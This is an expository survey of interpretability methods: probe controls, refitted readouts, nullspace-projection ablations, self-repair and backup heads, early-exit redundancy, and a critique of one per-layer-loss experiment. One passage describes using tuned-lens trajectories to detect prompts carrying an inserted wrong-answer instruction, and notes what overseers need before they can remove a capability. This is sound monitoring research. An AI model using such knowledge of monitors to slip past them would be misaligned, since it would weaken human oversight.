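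Researchers can use a linear probe to test a layer for any property they can label, such as a word's part of speech or whether a request is harmful. Probes usually fail by learning the task themselves, or memorizing the examples, when the layer doesn't represent the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the standard control, training an identical probe on arbitrary labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have learned the task or memorized the examples instead of reading the property from the layer.

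Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied a version of this control to small models trained on three tasks. One task was parity, which is whether the bits so far contain an odd number of 1s. Probes for parity reached almost 100 per cent accuracy, while probes trained with the label sequences shuffled between inputs stayed at 50 per cent, the level of guessing.

It also helps to check how much can be predicted from the raw input alone. In another experiment, a probe had to identify which of two types of bracket was still open. Counts of the brackets seen so far were enough to get this right 75 per cent of the time, so Jiang also tested the probes on matched inputs with identical counts.

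### Separating the readout from the trunk

If researchers read one model's layers through the intermediate readouts it was trained with, and an ordinary model's layers through its final readout, the first model will look more decodable even if its layers compute exactly what they would have computed without the extra losses. Sharing one readout across all layers doesn't solve this. LayerSkip, for example, may have lowered the perplexity of middle layers partly by making them represent words in the directions the final readout uses.

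The remedy is to freeze both trunks, discard their readouts, and train new ones of equal capacity on every layer of both models, with the same data, number of steps and target. For language models, the target should be the actual next token, because tuned lenses train each model's readouts to imitate that model's own final predictions, which differ between the two models. Capacity must be equal because a larger readout can compensate for poor features from the trunk, as it did in Kubaty and colleagues' frozen networks.

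Zhang and colleagues trained a nested model with losses at layers 11, 16 and 20. At layer 5, which had no loss, its perplexity was 1,412. Refitting only the readout lowered this to 177. The model trained at random depths had about one-sixth of that perplexity, which works out to about 30.

| First five layers | Readout | Perplexity | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| no loss at layer 5 | trained for layer 11 | 1,412 | 7.25 |
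| no loss at layer 5 | refitted | 177 | 5.18 |
| loss at every depth | trained with the trunk | about 30 | about 3.4 |

The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimizes, so it is the natural scale for dividing up the gap:

readout: ln 1,412 − ln 177 ≈ 2.08

trunk: ln 177 − ln 30 ≈ 1.8

The readout therefore accounts for about 54 per cent of the gap and the trunk for the rest. The factor of six is approximate, but the random-depth model's perplexities were 55 at layer 2 and 26.5 at layer 11, and any value between these would put the readout's share between 52 and 64 per cent. Subtracting the raw perplexities instead would put it at 89 per cent and understate the trunk's contribution.

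The result is similar across all twenty depths. Refitting the three-exit model's readouts lowered its average log-perplexity from 5.90 to 4.41, which closed 57 per cent of the gap to the random-depth model's 3.28.

These figures could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues describe the refitting as needing little compute, and longer training might have lowered the 177, which would reduce the trunk's share. But the random-depth model used one readout for its first eleven layers. A new readout fitted to layer 5 alone might have done better than 30, which would increase the trunk's share. Measuring the split exactly would require fully training new readouts on both trunks.

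Refitting can show that two trunks differ, but the extra losses may not be the only reason, because the readouts used in training also influence the trunk. Across sixteen settings of local learning, Yin and colleagues found that giving each block its own output map instead of a shared one raised perplexity by 6.6 per cent on average.

Even in a fair comparison, the accuracy of a linear readout depends on both how much of a quantity a model represents and how linearly it represents it, as *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) points out. Training a small nonlinear readout on both models helps to separate these factors. If per-layer losses raise linear accuracy but leave nonlinear accuracy unchanged, they have probably changed the form of the information and not the amount. In Jiang's models, nonlinear probes gained less than one percentage point over linear ones at the layers where a property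 first became clearly readable, but about six points at the first layer of one model. Linear probes are therefore most likely to miss information in early layers, where per-layer losses should have the largest effect.

### Readable information that the model doesn't use

A probe can find information that does not affect the model's answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples chosen so that a particular linguistic property did not help. Probes could still recover the property, sometimes with about 80 per cent accuracy.

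Probes can be most accurate at a layer where the tokens they read no longer affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects and give their answer from a summary token. In the middle layers, probes could read the count only weakly from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens with ones from another image changed the answer. In the final layers, probes were more than 90 per cent accurate on the same tokens, but replacing them had no effect, probably because the summary token had already received the count.

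Readability may be enough for monitoring. Belrose and colleagues recorded how the tuned lens's predictions changed from layer to layer in a 12-billion-parameter model, then used these changes to train a detector on ordinary prompts only. On five of nine tasks, the detector was perfect or nearly perfect at spotting prompts with an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer, but it was much weaker on others. A simpler detector, which measured how unusual a middle layer's output was, did at least as well on eight of the nine. Removing a computation is harder because overseers also have to know that the model depends on the information the probe extracts.

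Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in a layer's output that most affected the lens, then removed each one from the model. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model's final output had a rank correlation of 0.89, so this lens mostly relied on features that the model also relied on.

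### Refitting the probe after an ablation

A common test of whether a model uses a property is to remove the direction that a probe found and see whether the model gets worse. Jiang shows that removing this direction doesn't remove the property. When Jiang trained a new probe on what was left, it recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In one transformer, probe accuracy was 100 per cent before and after the removal.

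Removing the number a probe reads can't establish whether the model needs a fact, because the same fact may also be stored elsewhere. Suppose a model's stream contains two numbers that both encode the fact y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model fails if its later layers use the first number, even though y is still present, and is unaffected if they use the second.

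Jiang's alternative uses an existing method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe on the layer and remove the direction it uses.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too.
3. Continue until no linear probe beats guessing, or until a fixed limit on the number of directions.
4. Remove all these directions while the model runs, and measure its accuracy.
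5. Remove the same number of random directions from the same layer for comparison.

The last step matters because removing many directions does damage whatever they contain. Jiang reports the damage as a relative drop:

(normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (normal accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

A drop of 1 means the model does no better than guessing. The table gives averages over four training runs. Bracket depth is the number of brackets currently open. Mamba is an architecture that updates a running memory instead of using attention.

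| Model and task | Directions removed | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer transformer, parity | 96 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

In the small models, removing a single direction had lowered performance by at most 5 per cent on parity and on a task about reordering three objects. Removing the larger set lowered it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. The models had therefore relied on the information, although the usual test had not detected this. The bracket result for Pythia is harder to interpret, because 256 directions are a third of the layer and removing random ones was already very damaging.

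In the two larger models, the new test usually failed to erase all the information, reducing probes to guessing in only 4 of 16 runs. Results also varied widely between runs. In one small Mamba model, removing 23 directions made parity unreadable to any linear probe, but the model still solved the task. It may have stored parity in a nonlinear form. Jiang also points out that the test doesn't show where information is computed, since a model can need information at a layer that didn't compute it.

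For bracket depth in Pythia-160M, probes were most accurate at the last of the twelve layers, but removing a single direction did the most harm at the eighth. The most readable layer also differed from the most sensitive one in the other two pretrained models that Jiang tested on brackets. Removing one direction measures only how fragile a layer is, but these results are enough to show that researchers shouldn't choose where to intervene based on where a probe is most accurate.

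### Which positions the loss covers

Jiang also found that readability in early layers can depend on which positions in the input have a training target. Two groups of four-layer transformers had losses only at the output. The first group learned to identify an open bracket's type only at the positions Jiang later probed. The second learned an equivalent task at every position where a bracket was open. At the second layer, probes for the bracket type scored 73 per cent in the first group and 99 per cent in the second.

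The number of targets doesn't explain the difference. Training on a random 2 per cent of positions gave 98 per cent at the same layer, with far fewer targets than the first group had. Jiang concludes that the choice of positions matters in these transformers, but reached this explanation after seeing the results and says it needs its own test. Small Mamba models, by contrast, became more readable as the number of targets rose.

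If the same is true of per-layer losses, engineers have to choose which tokens receive a loss as well as which layers. A loss applied only to the tokens where a model decides whether to refuse might leave the early layers less readable than one applied throughout the text. Jiang's experiments alone can't establish this, but it would be easy to test.

Researchers should also compare models that are equally good at the task. Jiang first compared two 1.4-billion-parameter models and found the bracket type readable in one and barely readable in the other. The difference disappeared when Jiang probed both at similar task accuracy. This precaution matters for per-layer losses because they often change the full model's accuracy.

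### What per-layer losses make more readable

There is good evidence that per-layer losses make the training target more decodable in earlier layers, even after accounting for the readout. Kubaty and colleagues' comparison of frozen and jointly trained networks supports this for image classes, because the readouts were the same size. Zhang and colleagues' refitted readouts support it for next-token prediction. In Shapiro's loops, the intermediate names that became readable were also training targets.

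There is much less evidence about other properties. The closest case is the speech model with an extra loss at layer 4, which gained phoneme information in its lower layers but got worse at recognizing speakers. Phonemes are related to the labels it was trained to predict, and the measurement used clusters instead of linear probes, so this is weak evidence about whether other properties are linearly decodable.

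Still, it is a reason not to assume that per-layer losses make everything easier to read. A loss for predicting the next token rewards a layer for representing whether a request is harmful only if that helps with the prediction. The loss could make harmfulness easier to read, have no effect, or replace it with information that is more immediately useful. Testing this would require training probes for harmfulness at every layer of two otherwise identical models, one trained with the extra losses and one without.

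## Measuring redundancy and self-repair

A linear readout can show that a layer's output contains a fact, but researchers use ablation to test whether the network needs that layer. The results can differ for layers and attention heads, since a model can have redundant layers without having redundant heads, or the reverse. For example, a model might reach most of its final answers by layer 16 of 32, and so rarely need the last 16 layers, but still depend on one irreplaceable head in layer 12. Another model might need all its layers but have spare heads in each.

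### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Removing a head changes the input of every later component, and those components may then behave differently. Researchers can separate the head's own contribution from these reactions because the residual stream is a sum. If c_i is what component i adds to the stream, the final readout gives the correct token y the score

U_y · (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n) / S

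where U_y is the part of the readout that scores y, and S is the number by which the final normalization divides the stream. Each component therefore adds its own share, U_y · c_i / S, to the score. This share is its direct effect. A head's total effect is the change in the score when researchers ablate it and let everything after it run on the altered stream.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

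self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, the components of a small model might contribute these amounts to the correct token's score:

| Component | Intact model | Head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| head A | 0.5 | 0 |
| head B, in a later layer | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a later feed-forward network | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| score | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Ablating head A removes a direct effect of 0.5, but the answer's score falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Head B contributes 0.2 of this by raising the score more than it did before the ablation, and the feed-forward network contributes the other 0.1 by lowering the score less.

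The difference can also be negative. Many early heads add almost nothing to the score directly but supply information that later heads depend on, so ablating them lowers the score more than their direct effect would suggest. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Breakage and repair offset each other in this measure, so it is most useful for heads near the output.

A network can be redundant without self-repair. In the three-layer network described earlier, layers 1 and 2 both computed whether a and b differ. When they differ, ablating layer 1 lowers u + v from 2 to 1. Layer 2 writes the same number as before, so the drop equals layer 1's direct effect and self-repair is zero. The answer doesn't change because 1 is still above the threshold of 3/4.

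### The Hydra effect and the part played by normalization

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. They ablated all the attention heads in one layer at once, by replacing the layer's attention output with its output from other prompts, and measured every later layer's direct effect on the model's top token. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less.

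These responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Researchers who had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 suspected that it came from dropout, which switches off random units during training and so trains a network to cope with missing parts. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

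Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. The repair was partial and varied erratically between tokens. Later components might restore most of a head's effect on one token, restore almost none on the next, and overcompensate on another.

They also traced part of self-repair, possibly 30 per cent, to normalization alone. S is proportional to the length of the stream. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else reacts, the change in score is

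(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop, even though no other head or feed-forward network has changed its output.

The type of ablation affects how often S falls. Rushing and Nanda examined one head of a 160-million-parameter model on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S fell on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Comparisons of self-repair between two models should therefore use the same type of ablation in both, and repeat the test with S held fixed.

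### Ablating backups together

Researchers have studied self-repair most closely on a task called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, is given text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". Three heads, known as name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Researchers measure success by the margin, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

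*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In small models trained on tasks such as sorting a sequence, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that ablating a group of early components together did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating each one alone.

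Testing every group of heads is impractical, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million sets of three. Gong and colleagues instead start from a known group, the name movers. They ablate each remaining head once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They prove that the second measurement can be necessary, because no method that examines heads one at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

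Their method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding the normalization fixed raised their method's figure to 98 per cent, so the heads' growing importance was not a side effect of rescaling. The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their usual outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight heads, though the random sets varied widely.

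The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The method's ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why the usual ways of scoring a head can disagree. Researchers can start with an altered prompt, insert the head's output from the original prompt, and measure the gain. Or they can start with the original prompt, insert the head's output from the altered one, and measure the loss. The two are related by

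loss = gain + interaction

If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, adding one to a model that has neither gains 1, but removing one from the intact model loses 0, so the interaction is −1. If the answer needs both heads, the gain is 0, the loss is 1 and the interaction is +1. The strongest name mover in GPT-2 small is much closer to the first case, since adding it gains 2.575 but removing it loses only 0.294. It ranks first among the 144 heads by gain and twelfth by loss.

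The paper also reports how the loss from ablating a head changes once the name movers are removed. A negative loss means ablating the head helps.

| Head | Role in earlier research | Loss, intact model | Loss, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 10, head 2 | backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| layer 11, head 2 | backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| layer 10, head 7 | favours the wrong name | −1.25 | 0.27 |

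These heads become more useful when the name movers are missing. But earlier researchers had singled out four of the eight backups as behaving most like name movers, and for three of those four the loss changed by at most 0.02. These three contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are present, so they don't take over when the name movers are missing. The two studies use different ablations and measures, and they don't directly contradict each other. Still, the 94 per cent measures how well a list of labels was recovered, and some heads on that list may not be backups.

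Removing more heads doesn't always do more damage. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed.

Another way to limit the search is to choose groups by the model's weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* groups heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match the directions another reads from. Ablating one such group reduced a model's ability to copy patterns from earlier in the text by 94.7 per cent. This shows that the group as a whole matters, but finding duplicates within it would still require ablating fewer heads at a time.

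### Compensation that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on when a component fails, although the word "backup" suggests a component that waits for that failure. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the score difference between the right and wrong verdicts.

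Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers changed their activity in steps. A setting λ of 1 is the usual activity, −1 is the activity for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They found that the contribution of a later unit r to the verdict was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A unit with a negative γ_r is a counterweight, which opposes the neurons' signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Both reactions in the small example above fit this pattern if ablating head A corresponds to λ = 0. Head B's own contribution would be 0.4 and its γ would be −0.2, giving 0.2 in the intact model and 0.4 after the ablation. The feed-forward network's own contribution would be −0.2 and its γ would be −0.1. Both units would therefore already have been responding to head A in the intact model.

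Of the 81 later units that the neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. A unit that stayed idle until the signal disappeared would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is often poor evidence that a network holds a second copy of a computation. When another component is removed, a counterweight that only opposes the answer can reduce the drop in score by opposing it less, but it can't supply the answer. A backup that can supply the answer is a greater concern for an overseer trying to remove a capability.

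However, the main experiments cover a single task, measured at a single token, and the researchers selected units whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law. This is good evidence that counterweights are common, but not that they explain all self-repair. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the effect, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. This may be because swapping in an opposite value shortens the residual stream less than removing a head does.

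*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect during ordinary use. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine between their outputs averaged about −0.2, so a layer writing as much as the one before it would cancel about a fifth of that layer's output. The amount cancelled depends on how much the previous layer writes, so ablating a layer also removes some of the cancellation that would have followed. This makes the ablated layer look less important than its output would suggest. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so the two are different phenomena.

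### Layers that a model can do without

Researchers test a layer by skipping it and passing its input straight to the next. *Is One Layer Enough?* did this in models that make predictions from tables of data, and measured performance after every later layer and at the output. In some cases, performance dropped sharply right after the skipped layer but recovered by the output. In the model TabPFN 2.5, performance typically did not recover when an early layer was skipped. Measuring only the final output would not distinguish a layer that does nothing from one whose absence later layers compensate for.

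An early exit removes all the later layers at once, so it tests something different from removing a single layer. A network might work well without any one of layers 17 to 32 but fail when all of them are removed.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimate how well a model suits early exits without training it for them. They apply the logit lens to layer l and calculate the cosine between the resulting token scores and the model's final ones. After rescaling this to a number s_l between 0 and 1, they combine it with the share of layers that an exit there would save:

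A_l = s_l^α × ((L − l)/L)^(1−α)

L is the number of layers, and α sets how much similarity counts relative to savings. The early-exit score is the average of A_l over all layers except the last.

They also ran an "oracle" that uses each token's final scores, which no real system would have before exiting. It exits at the earliest layer whose scores are similar enough to the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. The table gives the share of layers skipped on MMLU and on grade-school math problems.

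| Model | Early-exit score | Skipped, MMLU | Skipped, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

If the rescaling maps cosines of −1 and 1 to 0 and 1, a model whose intermediate scores were unrelated to its final ones would get between 0.47 and 0.50, whatever the value of α. A score of 0.5 does not mean that half the layers are redundant. Most of the models in the table score near or below that range, which is consistent with how little the oracle could skip.

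Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models offer less room for early exits, and suggest that better training leaves fewer redundant layers. The Llama models mostly fit this pattern, but the Qwen family's score rose from 0.36 to 0.41 and then 0.51 over three generations. GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, has the highest score of all, even though it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The paper describes this design as generally less suited to early exits. The score doesn't always match the oracle's results either. Qwen3-8B scores almost as high as Llama2-7B, but the oracle skipped less than 1 per cent of its layers.

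The oracle's results are also not a true upper limit. The oracle relies on the logit lens, which can underrate intermediate layers, and it requires similar scores across the whole vocabulary, although a layer only has to pick the same token. An oracle that used fitted readouts and compared only the chosen token would probably skip more.

Training for early exits raises the score. The LayerSkip version of Llama3-8B scores 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original. This is the closest comparison in the paper, but part of the rise may come from LayerSkip's extra data, its layer dropout, or a better match between the middle layers and the final readout. SpecEE, which adds early exits to Llama2-7B by another method, scores 0.52, the same as the original Llama2-7B.

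### How per-layer losses could affect layers and heads differently

A loss at layer 16 trains the network to produce a good answer by layer 16. On easy inputs, later layers then need to change little, so layer redundancy should rise. Püttschneider and colleagues' result for very deep networks is consistent with this.

The effect on heads is harder to predict. Suppose a head in layer 9 finds the right name, and a head in layer 10 would find it if the first one failed. The backup cannot help with the prediction at layer 9, so a loss there trains the first head more strongly to find the name. But that loss does nothing to remove the backup, because a duplicate doesn't raise the loss at layer 10, just as it didn't in the three-layer network.

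Per-layer losses might reduce counterweights more reliably. Under a single final loss, a head can write its answer too strongly as long as a later component tones it down. A loss right after the head penalizes that overconfidence directly, so later components may have less to correct. Ablating the head would then lower the score by an amount closer to the head's full direct effect. This would be a real change in the network, but it would not mean that the network had lost spare copies of the computation.

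The LayerSkip models' higher early-exit score and lower perplexity at middle layers suggest that the models can predict more tokens without the later layers, though neither result isolates the effect of the per-layer losses. Wei and colleagues' scores cover whole layers, so they can't show what happens to heads.

Kerce found that removing chosen heads had a much larger effect in the network with per-layer losses. This can mean that a removed head had lost its backups, or that it contributed more to the output. The figures below are invented to show the difference, with head B as a possible backup for head A.

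| Network | Direct effect of A | Damage from ablating A | Damage from ablating A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training, B backs up A | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| ordinary training, A does little | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| per-layer losses | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ablating head A does fifteen times more damage in the third network than in either of the others. Per-layer losses have removed a backup only if the ordinary network resembles the one in the first row. Checking this requires measuring direct effects and ablating the two heads together.

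## Whether per-layer losses separate functions into different attention heads

Kerce ran the most direct test of whether per-layer losses give attention heads separate functions, comparing two small transformers that differed only in whether they had a loss at every layer.

### The experiment

In both models, the residual stream is the sum of two parts:

x = x_t + x_e

The token stream x_t holds the token's own vector, which no layer can change. The contextual stream x_e starts at zero, and every attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to it. Each head also has a gate that multiplies its output by numbers between 0 and 1, so the model can reduce a head's output where it isn't useful. Kerce chose this design to leave the network fewer places for backup copies of a computation.

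Kerce used the attention patterns in the sixth and final layer to pick out two "entity" heads, which attend to mentions of people and things, and two "anchor" heads, which attend to syntactic landmarks. Kerce then set one pair's output to zero and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the capitalization task, the model must capitalize a word as it was earlier in the text. In the gender task, it must match pronouns to people. The Winograd task also involves pronouns, but resolving them takes knowledge of the world. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

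| Task | Cases | Heads removed | Per-layer losses | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | entity | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | anchor | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | entity | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

The positive Winograd figures mean that removing the heads slightly helped. The effect varied more between Winograd cases in the model with per-layer losses, with a standard deviation of 6.32 points against 0.63. When Kerce scaled the entity heads' attention from zero to 1.5 times its normal strength, capitalization changed smoothly in both models, but the range was about four times as wide in the model with per-layer losses.

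Kerce attributes the difference to backup pathways. In the control, these pathways compensate when a head is removed, so both the average effect and the spread stay small. A loss at every depth discourages such pathways.

### How much the ratios establish

The ratio of 23 means very little because both of the effects it compares may be zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Winograd effect runs from −0.38 to 3.12 points with per-layer losses and from −0.12 to 0.23 points in the control. The other two ratios are based on 16 and 8 cases.

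The tenfold difference in spread is stronger evidence that individual Winograd predictions depend more on the entity heads in the model with per-layer losses. But a change in probability also depends on the starting probability. Suppose removing a head lowers the correct token's score by 1 and leaves all other scores unchanged. A probability of 50 per cent then falls to 27 per cent, while a probability of 2 per cent falls to 0.7 per cent. The first drop is 18 times larger, although the head contributed the same amount to the score in both cases. Kerce does not report the starting probabilities, so some of the difference may come from one model being more confident than the other. Zeroing a head also removes any constant it normally adds, and Ahmad and colleagues note that the choice of ablation affects where a computation seems to be located.

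A heat map in Kerce's paper shows smaller capitalization effects than the table does, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The heat map also shows how removing the entity heads affected all three tasks.

| Model | Capitalization | Gender | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer losses | −2.7 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Control | −0.7 | −3.3 | 0.0 |

The absolute effects add up to 4.0 points in both models, so the control does not generally compensate for removed heads. Removing these two heads from the control hurts performance on gender more than removing either pair does in the model with per-layer losses. The control's heads also look at least as specialized, with about four-fifths of their total effect on one task, compared with two-thirds in the other model.

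Kerce interprets the control's row as a sign of entanglement, because its entity heads affect gender more than capitalization. This assumes that they are entity heads in the control too, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with all their weights leaves the network's calculation unchanged, so two training runs can easily give the same job to differently numbered heads. Kerce uses the same head numbers in both models without showing that the heads with those numbers have the same role in each.

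Comparing heads that have the same number in different models can be misleading. A companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), tested how often each head attends most strongly to the word a pronoun refers to. The best head in a two-stream model did so 48.3 per cent of the time, while the head with the same number in a standard transformer did so only 6.9 per cent of the time. But the standard transformer's best head, three layers earlier, scored 46.9 per cent.

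The last layer has six heads, so there are only 15 possible pairs. Ablating every pair in both models would avoid having to match heads by number and would show whether the chosen pairs are unusual. Kerce reports no ablations of randomly chosen heads, though these alone can do a lot of damage. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a control that removed random heads from GPT-Neo, matching the number taken from each layer, destroyed 97.1 per cent of the copying ability under study. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a random set the same size as the chosen group destroyed only 2.9 per cent.

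### The wrong layer for testing the explanation

Kerce ablated heads in the last layer, where only the feed-forward network and the final normalization come after them. Self-repair by later heads therefore can't explain why some ablations had little effect in the control. The feed-forward network might have compensated, earlier layers might already have written the same answer into the residual stream, or the heads might contribute little to those tasks.

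In both models, the last layer's heads also learn only from the final loss. The per-layer losses can affect them indirectly, by changing their input or the readout that all the layers share. But a model trained to predict well by its fifth layer might rely less on its sixth. A better test of Kerce's explanation would ablate heads in the first five layers, where the extra losses act directly and later heads could compensate.

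The steering result adds little independent support. Scaling a pair of heads to zero is the same as ablating it, and a smooth response is unsurprising when so little computation follows the heads.

Kerce also found that 26 per cent of predictions had settled by the first two layers with per-layer losses, compared with 5 per cent in the control. But Kerce read the intermediate predictions through a readout that had been trained at those depths only in the model with per-layer losses, so the comparison needs refitted readouts.

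The paper also groups predictions by features such as how early they settle and which heads are most active. These groups had almost no overlap with groups based on the raw activations, scoring 0.008 on a scale where chance agreement is 0 and identical groupings score 1. Kerce takes this as evidence that the features describe how the model computes instead of which words it is processing. But random groups would also score about zero, so the evidence that the features describe anything has to come from the ablations.

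Kerce acknowledges that the study is limited by its tiny models, simple texts and an architecture in which even the control is more constrained than an ordinary transformer, and that larger models might compensate in more sophisticated ways.

The evidence supports only the narrower finding that, in this pair of networks, the one with per-layer losses depended more on two particular heads for capitalization. Removing those heads also changed its Winograd predictions more. This could be an early sign of separation, but the heads could also have swapped functions or contributed more to the output. Kerce doesn't report results from several random seeds, and there seems to be no independent replication.

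### Measuring specialization by attention or by effect

Researchers often judge whether heads are specialized by looking at what they attend to. Kerce and Fox's specialization score, from their paper on the dual-stream architecture, does this for a whole layer. If a_i is the average attention pattern of head i, the score is the average over all pairs of heads of

1 − (a_i · a_j) / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖)

A pair of heads scores 0 if their attention patterns are identical and 1 if the patterns have no overlap. The score rises when heads develop different preferences, but also when their attention becomes sharper. Suppose one head puts 0.4 of its attention on the first of four tokens and 0.2 on each of the others, while a second head does the same but favours the second token. The score is 0.14. If each head now puts 0.85 on its favoured token and 0.05 on each of the others, the score rises to 0.88,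 although each head still favours the same token as before.

This probably explains some of the rise in the score that Kerce and Fox found when they gave their models more heads, because attention also became much more concentrated. Its entropy fell from 3.2 to 2.1.

A head can have a sharp attention pattern and still matter little to the model's output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compared two heads in TabPFN's first layer that had equally concentrated attention. Ablating one had a large effect, but ablating the other had almost none. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews similar results in language models. In one translation model with 48 heads, removing any of 17 heads substantially reduced quality. Some heads with clear patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical. Ordinary training therefore already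 produces some heads with distinct and important roles, so finding a few of them in a model trained with per-layer losses doesn't show that those losses separated the functions.

A better measure starts with a table showing how ablating each head affects each task. A specialized head has most of its effect on one task. Researchers can then compare the whole table, including heads they had no reason to pick, with the same table for a control. Kerce's heat map is a small version of this table, and it shows why the choice of heads matters.

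### What the two streams contribute

Both of Kerce's models had separate streams, so the experiment can't show how much the architecture contributed or whether the losses would have the same effect without it. Kerce and Fox's work on the dual-stream architecture gives a better idea of its drawbacks. In their default version, attention heads write to the token stream and feed-forward networks write to the contextual stream. Kerce's experiment used the stricter version, in which the token stream never changes.

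Kerce and Fox also restricted how heads exchange information. With fully independent heads, each head has its own slice of the stream, and neither attention nor the feed-forward networks can mix the slices. A compromise called Kronecker mixing lets attention heads exchange whole vectors, scaled by a single number for each pair of heads. These numbers form a readable table of which heads send information to which.

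| Change to the architecture | Loss before | Loss after | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.42 | 2.48 | 6% |
| Fully independent heads | 2.42 | 2.62 | 22% |
| Token stream frozen | 2.58 | 2.66 | 8% |

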